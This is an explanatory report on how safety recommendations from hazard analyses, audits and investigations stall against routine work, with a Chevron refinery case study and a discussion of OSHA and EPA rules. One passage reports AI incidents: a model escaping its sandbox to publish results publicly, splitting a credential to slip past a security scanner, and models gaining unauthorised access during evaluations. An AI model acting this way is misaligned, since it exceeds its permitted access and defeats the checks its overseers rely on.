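# How internal safety recommendations get implemented when they compete with routine work

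## What happens to a safety recommendation after the review

Organisations that run hazardous or complicated equipment review its safety at intervals and after something goes wrong. Most reviews end in recommendations, which are changes that reviewers, investigators, auditors or testers propose to remove or reduce a hazard. A recommendation might call for a new valve, a revised procedure or, at an AI company, a fix to the way it trains or monitors a model. The people who must make the change nearly always have other scheduled work. A refinery has fuel to produce, an airline has flights to operate, and an AI developer has models to train and release. This routine work uses the same hours, budgets and equipment as the safety work.

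After the review, different people make several decisions before the equipment is changed, and a recommendation can stall at any of them. The invented example below is set in a chemical plant because the chemical industry has described these steps in the most detail.

### From finding to closure

Suppose a plant pumps a flammable liquid into a storage tank, and a single automatic valve on the feed line shuts when the tank is full. A team examines the tank in a process hazard analysis, a structured review of what can go wrong in a plant that handles dangerous substances. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, requires plants that hold large quantities of such substances to do these analyses and update them at least every five years. A typical team includes engineers, operators, maintenance staff, safety specialists and managers, according to a 2025 article from the American Institute of Chemical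 Engineers (AIChE). In this example, the team asks what would happen if the valve stuck open. Its finding is that the tank would overflow, because nothing else would stop the flow.

Teams can miss a hazard of this kind. Some dismiss a severe scenario because it requires two simultaneous failures, although catastrophic incidents rarely have a single cause, according to AIChE. The US Department of Energy (2004), in a handbook for its contractors, warns of another common mistake, which is to record "the valve closes" as the consequence of overfilling and leave out the overflow itself.

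The team turns its finding into a recommendation, such as fitting a second shut-off valve. The wording is often less specific. According to the Department of Energy, teams usually alert managers to a problem and leave the remedy open, unless the problem is simple, the team is experienced or only one solution is obvious. One of the department's worked examples reads "Consider venting relief valve above ground level". Open wording leaves room for a better idea, but it also lets a manager consider the change, do nothing and claim to have complied. AIChE lists vague recommendations among the reasons corrective actions turn out incomplete or ineffective. The team also disbands once it has documented its analysis, so whoever handles the recommendation next has only the written analysis unless someone seeks out the former members.

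The decision belongs to operating management, the people who run the plant and answer for its output. They have four choices:

- accept the recommendation and fit the valve;
- accept it with a change, for example an independent sensor that stops the pump;
- decline it, perhaps because the team misread a drawing and a second valve already exists;
- defer it. A deferral is a recorded decision to do the work later, with a new date, such as the next planned shutdown.

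The Department of Energy lets managers consider cost and "other competing priorities" when they select and rank improvements, provided that they record their reasons. OSHA's guidance on declining a recommendation is narrower. According to AIChE's summary, an employer may decline only with evidence that the analysis contains a material factual error, that the measure is unnecessary to protect workers, that an alternative would protect them sufficiently, or that the measure is infeasible. Competing work is not one of these grounds, so an employer who is short of time should defer a recommendation rather than decline it. AIChE reports that companies often decline without citing any of the four grounds.

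Managers sometimes respond to a recommendation by assigning a staff member to look into it. Whether this counts as resolving the recommendation, as US law requires, depends on what the managers intended, according to the Louisiana Law Blog, which a law firm publishes. The blog distinguishes resolving a recommendation from implementing it, so managers can resolve a whole list in an afternoon meeting without changing anything at the plant.

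An accepted recommendation needs a completion date and an owner, the named person answerable for carrying it out. For the valve, the owner might be the plant's instrument engineer. The Department of Energy also wants a named person for the separate job of tracking and reporting progress. The recommendation now joins the backlog, which is all the recommendations the organisation has accepted but not yet closed, and it becomes overdue if it is still open after the agreed date. OSHA expects completion "as soon as possible", which usually means one to two years, according to the Louisiana Law Blog. Owners change jobs in that time. An owner may also have no say over the one thing the work depends on, which for a valve is when the line stops.

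In the meantime, the tank still has only one valve. The plant manager might take interim measures, which are temporary protections that stay in place until the permanent change is made, such as lowering the maximum fill level and posting an operator at the gauge during every delivery. A stricter option is a hold, which bars routine work from starting or continuing until a stated safety condition is met. A waiver is permission to proceed even though a hold or other requirement has not been met. Interim measures that rely on people's attention can weaken as the months pass, and having an operator at the gauge makes adding a second valve seem less urgent.

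Adding the valve involves planning and training as well as installation. Before the employer alters the line, OSHA's rules on managing change require it to consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, the procedures that need rewriting, the time required and who may authorise it. Staff whose jobs the change affects need training before the line restarts. Project engineers select and order the valve, and maintenance workers or contractors drain the line and fit it. They can also make mistakes, such as wiring the new valve to the same level sensor as the old one, so that a single fault disables both.

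Verification is a check that the change was made and does what the recommendation intended. An inspector who sees a second valve on the line knows only that it was fitted. In an example from the Department of Energy, an electrically operated valve that normally stands open cannot close when the power fails. Finding this fault requires checking the design or cutting the power and watching whether the valve closes.

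The last step is closure, the recorded decision that no further action is required. A manager or safety department usually makes this decision based on evidence from the recommendation's owner. Declined recommendations are closed as well as completed ones, so the number of closed items can overstate the number of changes made. The evidence is often weak. A contributor to guidance from the UK's Chemical Industries Association writes that, when specialists study a plant for a second time, the record of earlier actions is "nearly always spreadsheet based and lacking evidence". The contributor adds that engineering contractors keep better records because clients pay them for close-out reports. These claims are based on one practitioner's experience, not a survey. The Department of Energy tells each review team to check that the previous team's items are complete, but reviews are five years apart,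 so a wrongly closed recommendation can go unnoticed for years.

### Where recommendations come from

Safety recommendations in process plants come mainly from hazard analyses, incident investigations and compliance audits. OSHA requires employers to begin an investigation within 48 hours of any event that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release, and to audit their compliance at least every three years. In its *Discipline guidance*, the British regulator HSE also expects prompt follow-up of recommendations from checks on safety-related control systems.

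Routine work in a plant means running the process, maintaining it and building additions. Safety tasks mostly go to the operations, project and maintenance engineers who do that work, according to *How You Manage the Actions Coming through Process Safety Management Systems?* (2021), a conference abstract about a tracking tool for refineries. Overloaded engineers easily miss important actions, according to the abstract. It promotes the tool and gives no figures, but the allocation makes sense. The engineer who looks after a feed line already knows its drawings and faults, which a newcomer would have to learn before working on it.

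In aviation, pilots, cabin crew and mechanics report hazards, mechanics record defects in each aircraft's log, and investigators make recommendations after accidents. Some operators also analyse recorded flight data for risky trends. A safety management system brings these sources together. It is an organisation's formal arrangements for finding hazards, deciding on controls and checking that they work. *Implement Safety Management Systems in Aviation*, a page from the US accident investigator, the NTSB, lists four components of such a system, which are safety policy, risk management, assurance and promotion.

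Routine work here means flying the schedule and doing the inspections and repairs that return aircraft to service. The mechanics needed to modify a part across the fleet are also needed to get aircraft ready for the next morning, and both jobs require the aircraft to be on the ground.

**AI developers.** An evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. A training run is the long computation that adjusts a model's internal settings to improve its performance. A training environment is a task with a scoring rule, used to train a model by reinforcement learning. The model tries the task, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A release makes a model available to customers or the public. Routine work consists of building environments, keeping training runs going and preparing releases.

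Safety recommendations come from evaluations, deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards, reviews of incidents, and internal safety committees, which examine test results and advise a company's leaders. Outsiders sometimes make the attempts to break safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits testers from two government institutes with materially improving the company's security.

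One incident at OpenAI went through most of the same steps as the valve. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work unattended for long periods, which staff were using internally on a limited basis. The model had been told to post its results only to an internal channel, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain it, and then published them on a public website. In another case it split an access credential in two to get past a security scanner. OpenAI paused access as an interim measure. Its staff wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, trained the model to retain instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. To verify the changes, they replayed a small set of the situations in which the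 model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. As OpenAI notes, the model might not attempt the same thing again in a replay, so this is a looser check than opening and shutting a valve. The account also comes entirely from OpenAI.

A safety recommendation can also be delayed because nobody has looked for the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers several events, including three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The earliest took place in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress that relies on the company's own reply. After its review, Anthropic added evaluations for this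 behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, and renewed its efforts to repair or remove training environments that reward misconduct.

A gap in coverage is harder to see. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first deployed models with these filters in May 2025 but did not apply them to contractors' conversations until April 2026. Even thorough testing of the filters on customers' conversations would not have exposed the omission, because finding it required someone to ask where else the models were in use.

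Safety work at these companies also falls to people with other jobs. The person who wrote a training environment is best placed to fix its scoring rule, but is probably already writing the next environment. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic temporarily moved 150 product engineers to work primarily on security after the 2026 incidents. Many goals in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* also require people from many departments to coordinate.

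### Internal and external recommendations

The valve recommendation was internal, meaning that the plant's own team made it and the plant's managers decided what to do with it. An external recommendation comes from an outside investigator and goes to a company, a regulator or another body. Much of the published evidence on what happens to recommendations concerns external ones, because investigators, unlike most companies, keep public records.

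The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents but cannot compel anyone to follow its advice. Its *Board Order 022* defines a recommendation as "a specific and measurable course of action directed to a specific party", which is more precise than many internal recommendations. The recipient replies with a plan and a timetable, or refuses and gives reasons. Staff follow up at least once a year and ask for evidence such as photographs, new procedures or outside audits. Recipients should generally finish non-urgent work within three to five years. The Board then votes on the recommendation's status, and the recipient has no vote. "Closed – Unacceptable Action" means that the Board still thinks the recommendation is valid but no longer expects the recipient to act.

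At a plant, by contrast, the managers responsible for the work commonly also decide when it is done. A high closure rate in the CSB's records is therefore stronger evidence that the work was done than the same rate in a company's own records. The CSB also gives priority to changes with national effect, and its recommendations follow incidents or special studies, often with publicity. A plant's hazard analysis produces a long list of modest recommendations about accidents that have not happened, and few people outside the plant see it.

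Also, many external recommendations go to regulators. In 2016 the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to require safety management systems at all charter and commuter operators. It closed the recommendation in August 2024, after the FAA had issued a rule. Federal rule-making of this kind reveals little about how a maintenance engineer chooses between adding a second valve and fixing a broken pump.

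Recommendations addressed to a single company are more informative. In one case the CSB called for properly maintained hydrogen sulphide alarms at oilfield water-injection stations and site-specific programmes for testing them. A company that accepts such a recommendation has to assign it an owner and a due date, and the work then competes with the rest of the backlog for the same technicians. But the company knows an outside body is waiting for proof that the work was done, which is not true of most internal recommendations.

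## Why recommendations lose to routine work

When a busy team always takes routine jobs first, safety jobs wait much longer than the team's workload would suggest. Postponing maintenance also tends to create more routine work later, and managers notice a late delivery long before they notice the effects of a late repair. Proposed remedies fall roughly into five groups. An organisation can track every recommendation to closure, rank recommendations by risk, stop routine work until the fix is in place, give the decision to people independent of production, or show its progress to outsiders. Supporters of these remedies disagree about which to use, but they can all accept this explanation of why recommendations wait.

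### The queue

Suppose one maintenance team handles both routine jobs and safety jobs, and starts a safety job only when no routine job is waiting. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a standard formula for how long the average safety job waits before the team starts it:

W2 = W0 / ((1 − r1)(1 − r1 − r2))

The symbols have these meanings:

- W2 is the average wait of a safety job, in days.
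- r1 is the share of the team's capacity that routine jobs use, and r2 is the share that safety jobs use. If routine jobs arrive at a rate of 0.70 a day and take one day each on average, r1 is 0.70.
- W0 is the average time a new job waits for the team to finish whatever it is already doing, counting zero if the team is idle.

The example below assumes that jobs arrive at random and that the team does one job at a time, never interrupts a job, and takes jobs of the same class in the order they arrive. Job lengths follow an exponential distribution with an average of one day, so most jobs are short and a few are very long. With this distribution, a job under way will take another day on average, however long the team has already spent on it. The team is busy for a fraction r1 + r2 of the time, so W0 is r1 + r2 days.

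The formula comes from adding up everything a safety job has to wait for. It waits for the job in progress (W0), the routine jobs already in the queue, and the safety jobs that arrived before it. It also waits for every routine job that arrives in the meantime, because those jobs go ahead of it. The sum is W2 = W0 + r1W1 + r2W2 + r1W2, where W1 is the average wait of a routine job and equals W0 / (1 − r1). Solving for W2 gives the formula.

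With 0.70 routine jobs and 0.10 safety jobs a day, W0 is 0.80, and the average safety job waits 0.80 / (0.30 × 0.20), or about 13 days. If routine jobs rise to 0.85 a day, W0 is 0.95 and the wait is 0.95 / (0.15 × 0.05), or about 127 days. An increase of about a fifth in routine work makes the average wait for safety work more than nine times as long.

| Routine jobs per day | Safety jobs per day | Order of work | Average routine wait | Average safety wait |
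|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.10 | Routine first | 2.7 days | 13.3 days |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | Routine first | 6.3 days | 126.7 days |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | Order of arrival | 19 days | 19 days |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | Safety first | 21.1 days | 1.1 days |

A manager who watches only the routine jobs would see little wrong at the higher load, since their average wait has risen from about three days to about six. The safety backlog might not look alarming either, because jobs that arrive at 0.10 a day and wait 127 days make a list of about 13. But if routine work rises again, to 0.90 jobs a day, routine and safety jobs together use all the team's capacity, and the safety backlog grows without limit while routine jobs still wait only about 10 days.

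Putting safety jobs first at the same load cuts their wait to about one day but raises the routine wait from about 6 days to 21. People waiting for routine jobs, such as pump repairs, would soon complain to the plant manager. The average wait across all jobs is 19 days whichever class goes first, and reducing it takes a bigger team or less work. If neither is possible, managers might reserve part of the team's time for safety work, or order the safety jobs by the risk each one removes per day of work.

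No real plant would match these figures exactly. Managers can shorten the wait by paying for overtime, bringing in contractors or moving an urgent repair to the front of the queue. The wait can also grow, because a hazard analysis can produce dozens of recommendations in one week, teams sometimes abandon safety jobs halfway through when something breaks down, and some work has to wait for a shutdown whatever its place in the queue. The useful part of the result is that the wait climbs steeply as spare capacity runs out, which also happens with other patterns of arrivals and job lengths.

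### The capability trap

The calculation also treats the amount of routine work as fixed. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) argue that postponing improvement makes routine work harder to keep up with. They did more than a dozen case studies over a decade, in industries including chemicals, oil, cars and semiconductors. Their theory began with two improvement programmes at a large car maker, and it concerns productivity in general, of which safety is only a part.

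In their model, output depends on how long people work and on the capability of the process, meaning what each hour of work produces. A 20% longer working week might raise output by 20%, but only while the overtime lasts. Time spent on improvement raises the output of every later hour, though the gain takes a few months to appear for something simple, such as machine yield in a workshop, and several years for something as complicated as product development. Capability also declines without upkeep, because machines wear and procedures go out of date.

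When output falls short of the target, managers usually press people to work harder. Staff first give up breaks and evenings. Once those run out, they take time from maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises at once, since a machine that misses its service today still runs tomorrow. Then breakdowns increase, output falls below target again, and staff have even less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call the time before the breakdowns a "grace period" and the whole cycle the capability trap. Escaping it is unpleasant because taking working machines out of service for maintenance lowers output before raising it.

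The chemical company DuPont was in this position in 1991. An internal comparison showed that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the best companies in its industry, yet its plants were available to run 10–15% less of the time. Its mechanics also worked more overtime, even though it employed more of them per dollar of plant value. *Playing the Maintenance Game* (Carroll, Sterman and Marcus, 1997) discusses the maintenance study that followed, and Repenning and Sterman report its design and results.

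A DuPont manager, Winston Ledet, and his team built a computer model of plant maintenance that reproduced the decline in maintenance after the cost cuts of the 1970s. Mechanics had to repair critical machines when they broke, so managers who needed savings cut planned maintenance instead. Breakdowns increased, which left fewer mechanics for planned work. Operators who were already behind schedule then became less willing to release equipment for servicing.

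The team turned the model into a role-playing game and used it in two-day workshops, where staff ran an imaginary plant with frequent breakdowns. Players who increased planned maintenance saw costs rise and running time fall before both improved. About 1,200 people had attended by the end of 1992, and the workshop groups drew up plans for their own plants.

DuPont measured pump reliability by the average time between failures. At plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, this time rose by an average of 12% with each doubling of cumulative operating experience, and direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%. At 23 comparable plants without the programme, the time between failures rose by 5% per doubling and direct maintenance costs rose by 7%.

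This is better evidence than most management case studies because it has a comparison group. But Repenning and Sterman do not say how many plants adopted the programme or how DuPont chose them. Plants with keener managers may have joined first and might have improved anyway. The results also cover pumps and budgets but include no accident figures. Company-wide job cuts later weakened the programme. One of the modellers had predicted something similar, that managers would take people off the work as soon as the problems declined.

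A BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the same workshops in 1994. Its maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months. By 1998 the average time between pump failures had risen from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents and lost hours had fallen to a quarter of their earlier level. The refinery's own staff supplied these figures. The workshops were not the only change during those years, since BP also tried to sell the site and announced its closure.

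A team at Lima stopped the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. The repair took two weeks and cost $5,000. For eight years, some of the team had known about the waste and how to stop it. They had most of the equipment on site but believed there was no time for this kind of work.

The capability trap explains delays in some kinds of safety work better than in others. Replacing a worn pump seal prevents a leak and saves future repairs, so the mechanics eventually get their time back. Adding a second shut-off valve to a tank that has never overflowed saves them no time, and someone has to test the new valve. A plant that postpones the seal will have more breakdowns, but it could postpone the valve for twenty years with no effect on output unless the tank overflows.

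### What managers can see

Repenning and Sterman took the title of their article, "Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened," from an engineer at a car company who was explaining why colleagues preferred urgent repairs to prevention. A missed delivery has a date and a customer who complains, but nobody can point to the day a new valve prevented an accident. A project leader at one company in the study said he owed his promotions to delivering under pressure, and Repenning and Sterman argue that senior managers with this background tend to promote people like themselves.

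Managers can also learn the wrong lesson from pressing people harder. In an example from the article, a department needs six more hours of productive work per person each week. Under pressure, staff gain two hours by cutting breaks and four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees six extra hours and concludes that staff had been slacking, when only a third of the gain came from extra effort. The damage from skipping training and improvement appears months later, when it looks like a new problem.

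Staff often make this worse by hiding what they have skipped. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each overstated their progress and hoped someone else's defects would be found first. A skipped safety recommendation is easy to hide in such a meeting because overdue work on a valve, for example, usually causes no trouble that week.

Some prevention produces visible results. Pump failures at the Lima refinery fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998, and the numbers were large enough for anyone there to see the improvement. But a major fire might happen only once in several decades, so a refinery cannot judge its fire prevention by counting fires. It has to rely on indirect evidence, such as leaks, near misses and equipment measurements. Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, had measured a pipe that later burst, but in the wrong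 places.

### The pipe at Chevron's Richmond refinery

The pipe burst on 6 August 2012. Hot gas oil formed a vapour cloud around 19 employees and caught fire about two minutes later. All 19 survived, and six Chevron employees suffered minor injuries. About 15,000 people from nearby communities sought medical treatment over the following weeks. According to the Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015), Chevron's own specialists had recommended inspecting or replacing the pipe several times in the previous ten years. The trade magazine ISHN, citing a draft by the same investigators, put the number at at least six.

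The cause was sulphidation corrosion, in which sulphur compounds in hot oil react with steel and thin the pipe wall. Carbon steel with less than 0.10% silicon can corrode up to 16 times faster than carbon steel with more. The manufacturing standard for this pipe set no minimum silicon content, so neighbouring sections could thin at very different rates. The 52-inch section that burst contained 0.01% silicon, and the elbow next to it contained 0.16%. The wall was originally a third of an inch thick. Near the rupture it averaged about 40% thinner than a dime, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Board Tells Chevron to Check Refineries for Damage* (2013).

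Inspectors cannot see how much silicon a pipe contains, so they have to check every section to find the weak ones. The alternative is to replace the line with steel containing at least 9% chromium, which corrodes about nine times more slowly than carbon steel and does not vary this way from section to section. Chevron's specialists asked for both measures, at different times.

| Date | Who made the recommendation | What they recommended | What happened |
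|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | A refinery employee, then the unit's inspector | More inspection, and better steel at the 2007 shutdown | Planners replaced only the part beyond the pumps |
| February 2006 | Five specialists, in a plan for the unit's top manager | Sensors to check the whole line for thin sections | The manager agreed, but the refinery fitted them to only a small part of the line |
| September 2009 | Metallurgists at Chevron's central technology company | Inspection of every section of hot carbon steel pipe | The refinery did not inspect every section of this line |
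| Before the 2011 shutdown | The refinery's materials group | Replacement with 9% chromium steel | Planners refused |
| Before the 2011 shutdown | A review by engineers and shutdown planners | Replacement with 5% chromium steel | Planners refused |

The refinery could replace the pipe only while the crude oil unit was shut down. Planned major shutdowns took place in 2007 and 2011, and the next was due in 2016, so a job that missed one had to wait four or five years for another.

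Chevron wanted each shutdown to include only the work that had to be done then. More than a year beforehand, managers wrote criteria for this, which the company called the Framing Document. A core team from operations, inspection, design, process engineering, capital projects and maintenance checked every request against the criteria. Requests that met them received a priority score based on health, safety, environmental and production effects, and refinery managers decided how far down the list to go. Requests that failed received no score, and the managers did not review them. The pipe failed the criteria, so nobody compared its risk with that of other work.

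Work qualified for the 2007 shutdown if equipment needed it to run for ten years without further inspection or maintenance, or if it addressed a high-risk reliability problem supported by evidence. The core team checked the pipe's thickness readings in the inspection database and concluded that the pipe could safely run until the next shutdown. Those readings came from fittings with relatively high silicon, which had corroded slowly.

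In 2002 the refinery unit's inspector made extra checks and found corrosion in the section that later burst. Because that section was not one of the official measuring points, Chevron's guidelines required the inspector to record the finding as a note. But the core team worked from the database, and nobody inspected the section again.

The 2006 recommendation got further because the unit's top manager approved it. It called for "guided wave bracelets", an experimental type of sensor that fits around a pipe and monitors it continuously. The refinery did not put any on the section that burst, and those it did install gave unreliable data. It then went back to measuring thickness at selected points and did not check every section by hand, although the specialists had asked for the sensors because some sections might be corroding faster than others. A record could have accurately listed this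 recommendation as accepted and the sensors as installed while the hazard remained.

Managers made the criteria stricter for 2011. They dropped the ten-year rule, and the core team was now supposed to refuse inspections, repairs and replacements unless the equipment would otherwise force a shutdown or a cut in output within five years. The shutdown's aims still included safety work, but work on a pipe with good readings could not qualify. The Chemical Safety Board points out that the process required measurements before work meant to obtain them could be approved.

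During the 2011 shutdown, inspectors found that parts of a 12-inch line had become dangerously thin. The adjoining 8-inch line, which later burst, was the same age, was made of the same type of steel and carried the same oil under similar conditions. Chevron replaced the thin parts of the 12-inch line and left the 8-inch line in service.

Readings from the 8-inch line did raise one alarm, indicating that before 2016 its wall would be thinner than 0.14 inches, the level at which Chevron's engineers had to re-examine a pipe. An engineer had calculated a much lower structural minimum, 0.036 inches, for one small component. Staff applied that figure to the whole line and lowered the alarm level to 0.1 inches, which postponed replacement to 2016. An industry guide gives a default minimum of 0.11 inches for pipes of this size. According to the investigators, using that default should have required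 the planners to discuss replacing the line in 2011.

The people who understood the danger had little power over the shutdown. The central metallurgists could only advise the refinery. In a 2009 report, they warned that this kind of corrosion often ends in a sudden rupture and a large fire, and the pipe fell in the top priority group under the report's ranking system. The refinery's reliability department agreed that the inspections were important but considered them "an ambitious, unfunded, and unsupported initiative" that it could not complete with its normal budget and staff. So the refinery's specialists asked for new pipe instead, and that request went to the shutdown planners.

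Staff could also appeal informally by asking the unit's top manager to approve work that did not meet the criteria, but nobody did so for the pipe replacement. The investigators say this was because the metallurgical and reliability staff had no experience persuading senior managers, and no senior manager was responsible for the 2009 recommendations. They do not claim that an appeal would have succeeded. In early 2012 a company-wide equipment specialist visited and found that the refinery was not following the 2009 guidance, but he met only inspection and reliability staff, who could not approve the work.

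At Richmond, safety recommendations competed with routine work indirectly, through Chevron's rules for planning shutdowns. The rules kept shutdowns short and required anyone who wanted to add a job to justify it. The Chemical Safety Board describes no meeting at which a manager weighed the risk from the pipe against lost production, because Chevron had settled that trade-off in advance through these rules. Rules like these make sense for most requests, since people always propose more work than a shutdown has time for, but they worked badly for a hazard that the usual measurements were likely to miss.

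Replacing the pipe was a realistic demand. Chevron's refinery in El Segundo, also in California, had installed stainless steel in the same part of a nearly identical unit in 2001, according to Oil & Gas Journal. Inspecting every vulnerable pipe component was a much larger job. After the fire, Chevron checked all 4,600 in the Richmond crude unit and found four that were corroding faster than their neighbours. Staff at the refinery had not known about these four, any of which might eventually have burst.

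## The case for tracking every recommendation to closure

People complain when a routine job runs late, but often nobody is waiting for a safety recommendation. At Richmond, no senior manager was responsible for the metallurgists' 2009 recommendations, so when the reliability department decided it could not afford the inspections, nobody with a larger budget was accountable for that decision. Supporters of tracking believe that most recommendations fail this way. They want every recommendation in one register with a named owner, a due date and an agreed standard of proof, and a senior manager to ask about the late ones.

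The argument for tracking every recommendation to closure works best for cheap and simple jobs. The butane repair at the Lima refinery took two weeks but was delayed for eight years. If it had been given a named owner and a due date, somebody would have had to find the time or explain why the refinery could not spare it.

Tracking every recommendation to closure means that managers decide whether to carry out each one. Without a register, they can leave a recommendation until people forget it, even though nobody has judged the hazard acceptable. A manager who declines in writing to install a second valve, for example, has to give a reason, which an engineer can dispute. The rival remedies, ranking recommendations and stopping work for them, also need a list, because an organisation can do neither for a recommendation that nobody remembers.

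### OSHA's duties

OSHA wrote much of this view into its process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119. Paragraph (e)(5) sets out what an employer must do with the results of a process hazard analysis. The table applies these duties to the tank with one shut-off valve and lists the failings that auditors often find, according to Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Unmask Myriad Mistakes*.

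| Duty | At the tank | Common failing |
|---|---|---|
| Address recommendations promptly | Managers review the team's list soon after the analysis | The review takes longer than the customary 90 days |
| Resolve them in a timely manner and document the resolution | Managers accept the second valve, or decline it with evidence | Managers reject items without a proper justification |
| Document what actions the employer will take | "Fit a second shut-off valve with its own level sensor" | The action does not deal with the problem the team raised |
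| Complete actions as soon as possible, to a written schedule | The valve has a date, tied to the next time the line stops | Work drifts because owners change jobs, money runs short or other work comes first |
| Tell the staff affected | Operators and mechanics learn what will change and when | Managers tell nobody, or keep no record of having done so |

The rule sets no specific number of days for any of this. *Regulatory Requirements for PHA Recommendations* (2018), a white paper from the consultancy Primatech, quotes OSHA's explanation that "as soon as possible" means "with all due speed", considering the recommendation's complexity and the difficulty of carrying it out, and this explanation does not list a heavy workload as a consideration. According to the Louisiana Law Blog, OSHA accepted when it made the rule that unusual circumstances might justify a longer period, and that a plant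 need not always finish every recommendation before starting up.

Because the plant has to tell staff about a recommendation, they can follow up if it is late, as they already can with routine jobs. An operator who knows that a second valve is due in September can ask about it in October. Auditors accept several ways of telling staff, such as a presentation at a safety meeting or online training with a short test, provided the plant keeps a record.

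Employers must also keep the analysis and the documented resolution of each recommendation for the life of the process, which may be decades. An engineer who joins long after the decision should therefore still be able to find out why the tank has only one valve.

### Declining a recommendation

To "resolve" a recommendation, in OSHA's sense, an employer either adopts it or justifiably declines it. Declining takes written evidence for at least one of the four grounds described earlier. At the tank, they might look like this:

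- **The analysis contains a material factual error.** The team assumed that the pump could overfill the tank, but the vessel feeding it holds too little liquid.
- **The measure is unnecessary to protect workers.** The tank stands in a remote yard that neither the employer's staff nor contractors enter.
- **An alternative gives sufficient protection.** An independent sensor stops the pump before the tank is full.
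- **The measure is infeasible.** The pipe has no section where a second valve would work.

The second ground concerns only people who work at the site, so, read literally, it would let an employer decline a measure that protects only the neighbours. The fourth is the easiest to apply too broadly, since a manager short of money or staff may sincerely describe a job as infeasible. A separate rule from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates many of the same plants to protect the public, is stricter on this point. Where the rule requires certain refineries and chemical plants to adopt safer equipment or methods, they cannot claim that a measure is impracticable solely because it raises costs or reduces profits, according to the text reproduced by J. J. Keller (2024).

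OSHA's older guidance also required an employer who rejected a recommendation to tell the team that made it, and then to deal quickly with anything the team proposed instead. Telling the team gives the people who found the hazard a chance to object, but it takes some effort because the team has usually disbanded by then. Chemical Processing's *OSHA Issues Updated Process Safety Management Enforcement Guidance* (2024) reported that OSHA replaced that guidance on 26 January 2024. According to AIChE, the new directive keeps the four grounds.

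Partly because of the risk of lawsuits, Primatech advises teams to write "Consider installing a relief valve" rather than "Install a relief valve". If a company rejected the blunter version and then had an accident, a court might treat it as evidence that the company ignored something its own engineers thought essential. The white paper also gives better reasons: teams rarely have time to research a remedy, and one recommendation may conflict with another. Once managers have accepted an item, however, Primatech considers a direct instruction appropriate. A register can therefore record both the team's suggestion and the action managers agreed to. If it records only the suggestion, the owner is required only to consider a valve, not to install one.

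### The EPA's 2024 rule

The EPA's rule on chemical accidents repeats OSHA's paragraph (e)(5) almost word for word. In 2024 the agency added a requirement that plants tell it why they declined recommendations about natural hazards, loss of power, and the siting of equipment and buildings, according to the law firm Williams Mullen. The requirement applies to Programs 2 and 3, the stricter two of the EPA's three regulatory tiers. Plants in Program 3, the strictest, must also explain why they declined recommendations about gaps between current safety standards and those to which a process was built.

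The change let an outsider read a manager's reasons, and it is harder for a manager to write "not necessary" when people other than colleagues can see it.

The requirement may not last, because on 24 February 2026 the EPA proposed to remove it, along with much else in the 2024 rule. The public sent about 31,000 comments, and lawyers at Spencer Fane expected a final rule late in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). The campaign group Earthjustice still described the change as a proposal on 24 September (*Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*). Until a final rule appears, the 2024 requirements stand, although several of them do not begin until May 2027 (Beveridge & Diamond, *RMP Rulemaking Redux*). Plant managers have reason to hesitate before building new procedures around them, because the EPA issued similar requirements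 in 2017, suspended the main ones, and withdrew or altered many in 2019 (Sidley, *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update*, 2026).

EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) justifies the proposal partly by the lack of specific data showing that the current requirements reduce accidental releases. EPA expects the whole package to save companies about $235–242 million a year. Roughly 70% of that comes from no longer requiring plants to adopt safer technology, so the total is weak evidence of what it costs companies to explain why they refused a recommendation.

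OSHA would still expect written evidence from plants covered by its process safety rule, so for them the proposal would mainly change who sees the reasons for refusing a recommendation. The loss would be greater at Program 2 plants, because OSHA's rule does not cover their processes and the EPA's requirement may be the only one that makes them justify a refusal.

### What a register contains

A register can be a spreadsheet or a specialised database. The example below is an invented entry for the tank.

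| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Hazard analysis of January 2026, item 7 |
| Hazard | Feed valve sticks open, tank overflows, vapour ignites |
| Team's wording | Consider a second means of stopping the flow |
| Decision | Accepted by the operations manager, 20 February 2026 |
| Action | Fit a second shut-off valve with its own level sensor |
| Owner | The instrument engineer, by name |
| Due date | Original: 30 September 2026. Current: 30 November 2026 |
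| Reason for deferral | Supplier delivered the wrong valve |
| Interim measure | Lower maximum fill level, which the shift supervisor checks weekly |
| Evidence for closure | Approval number for the change, revised drawing, record of a test with the old sensor disconnected |
| Who closes it | A process safety engineer who did not do the work |

Keeping the original date matters because, if the owner can overwrite it, the valve never shows as overdue, however many times the date moves. Plants already limit extensions for temporary changes to equipment. According to Chemical Processing, good practice is to allow six months at most and only two or three extensions, after which the plant must reverse the change or make it permanent. A plant could apply the same limit to deferrals and require a more senior signature each time.

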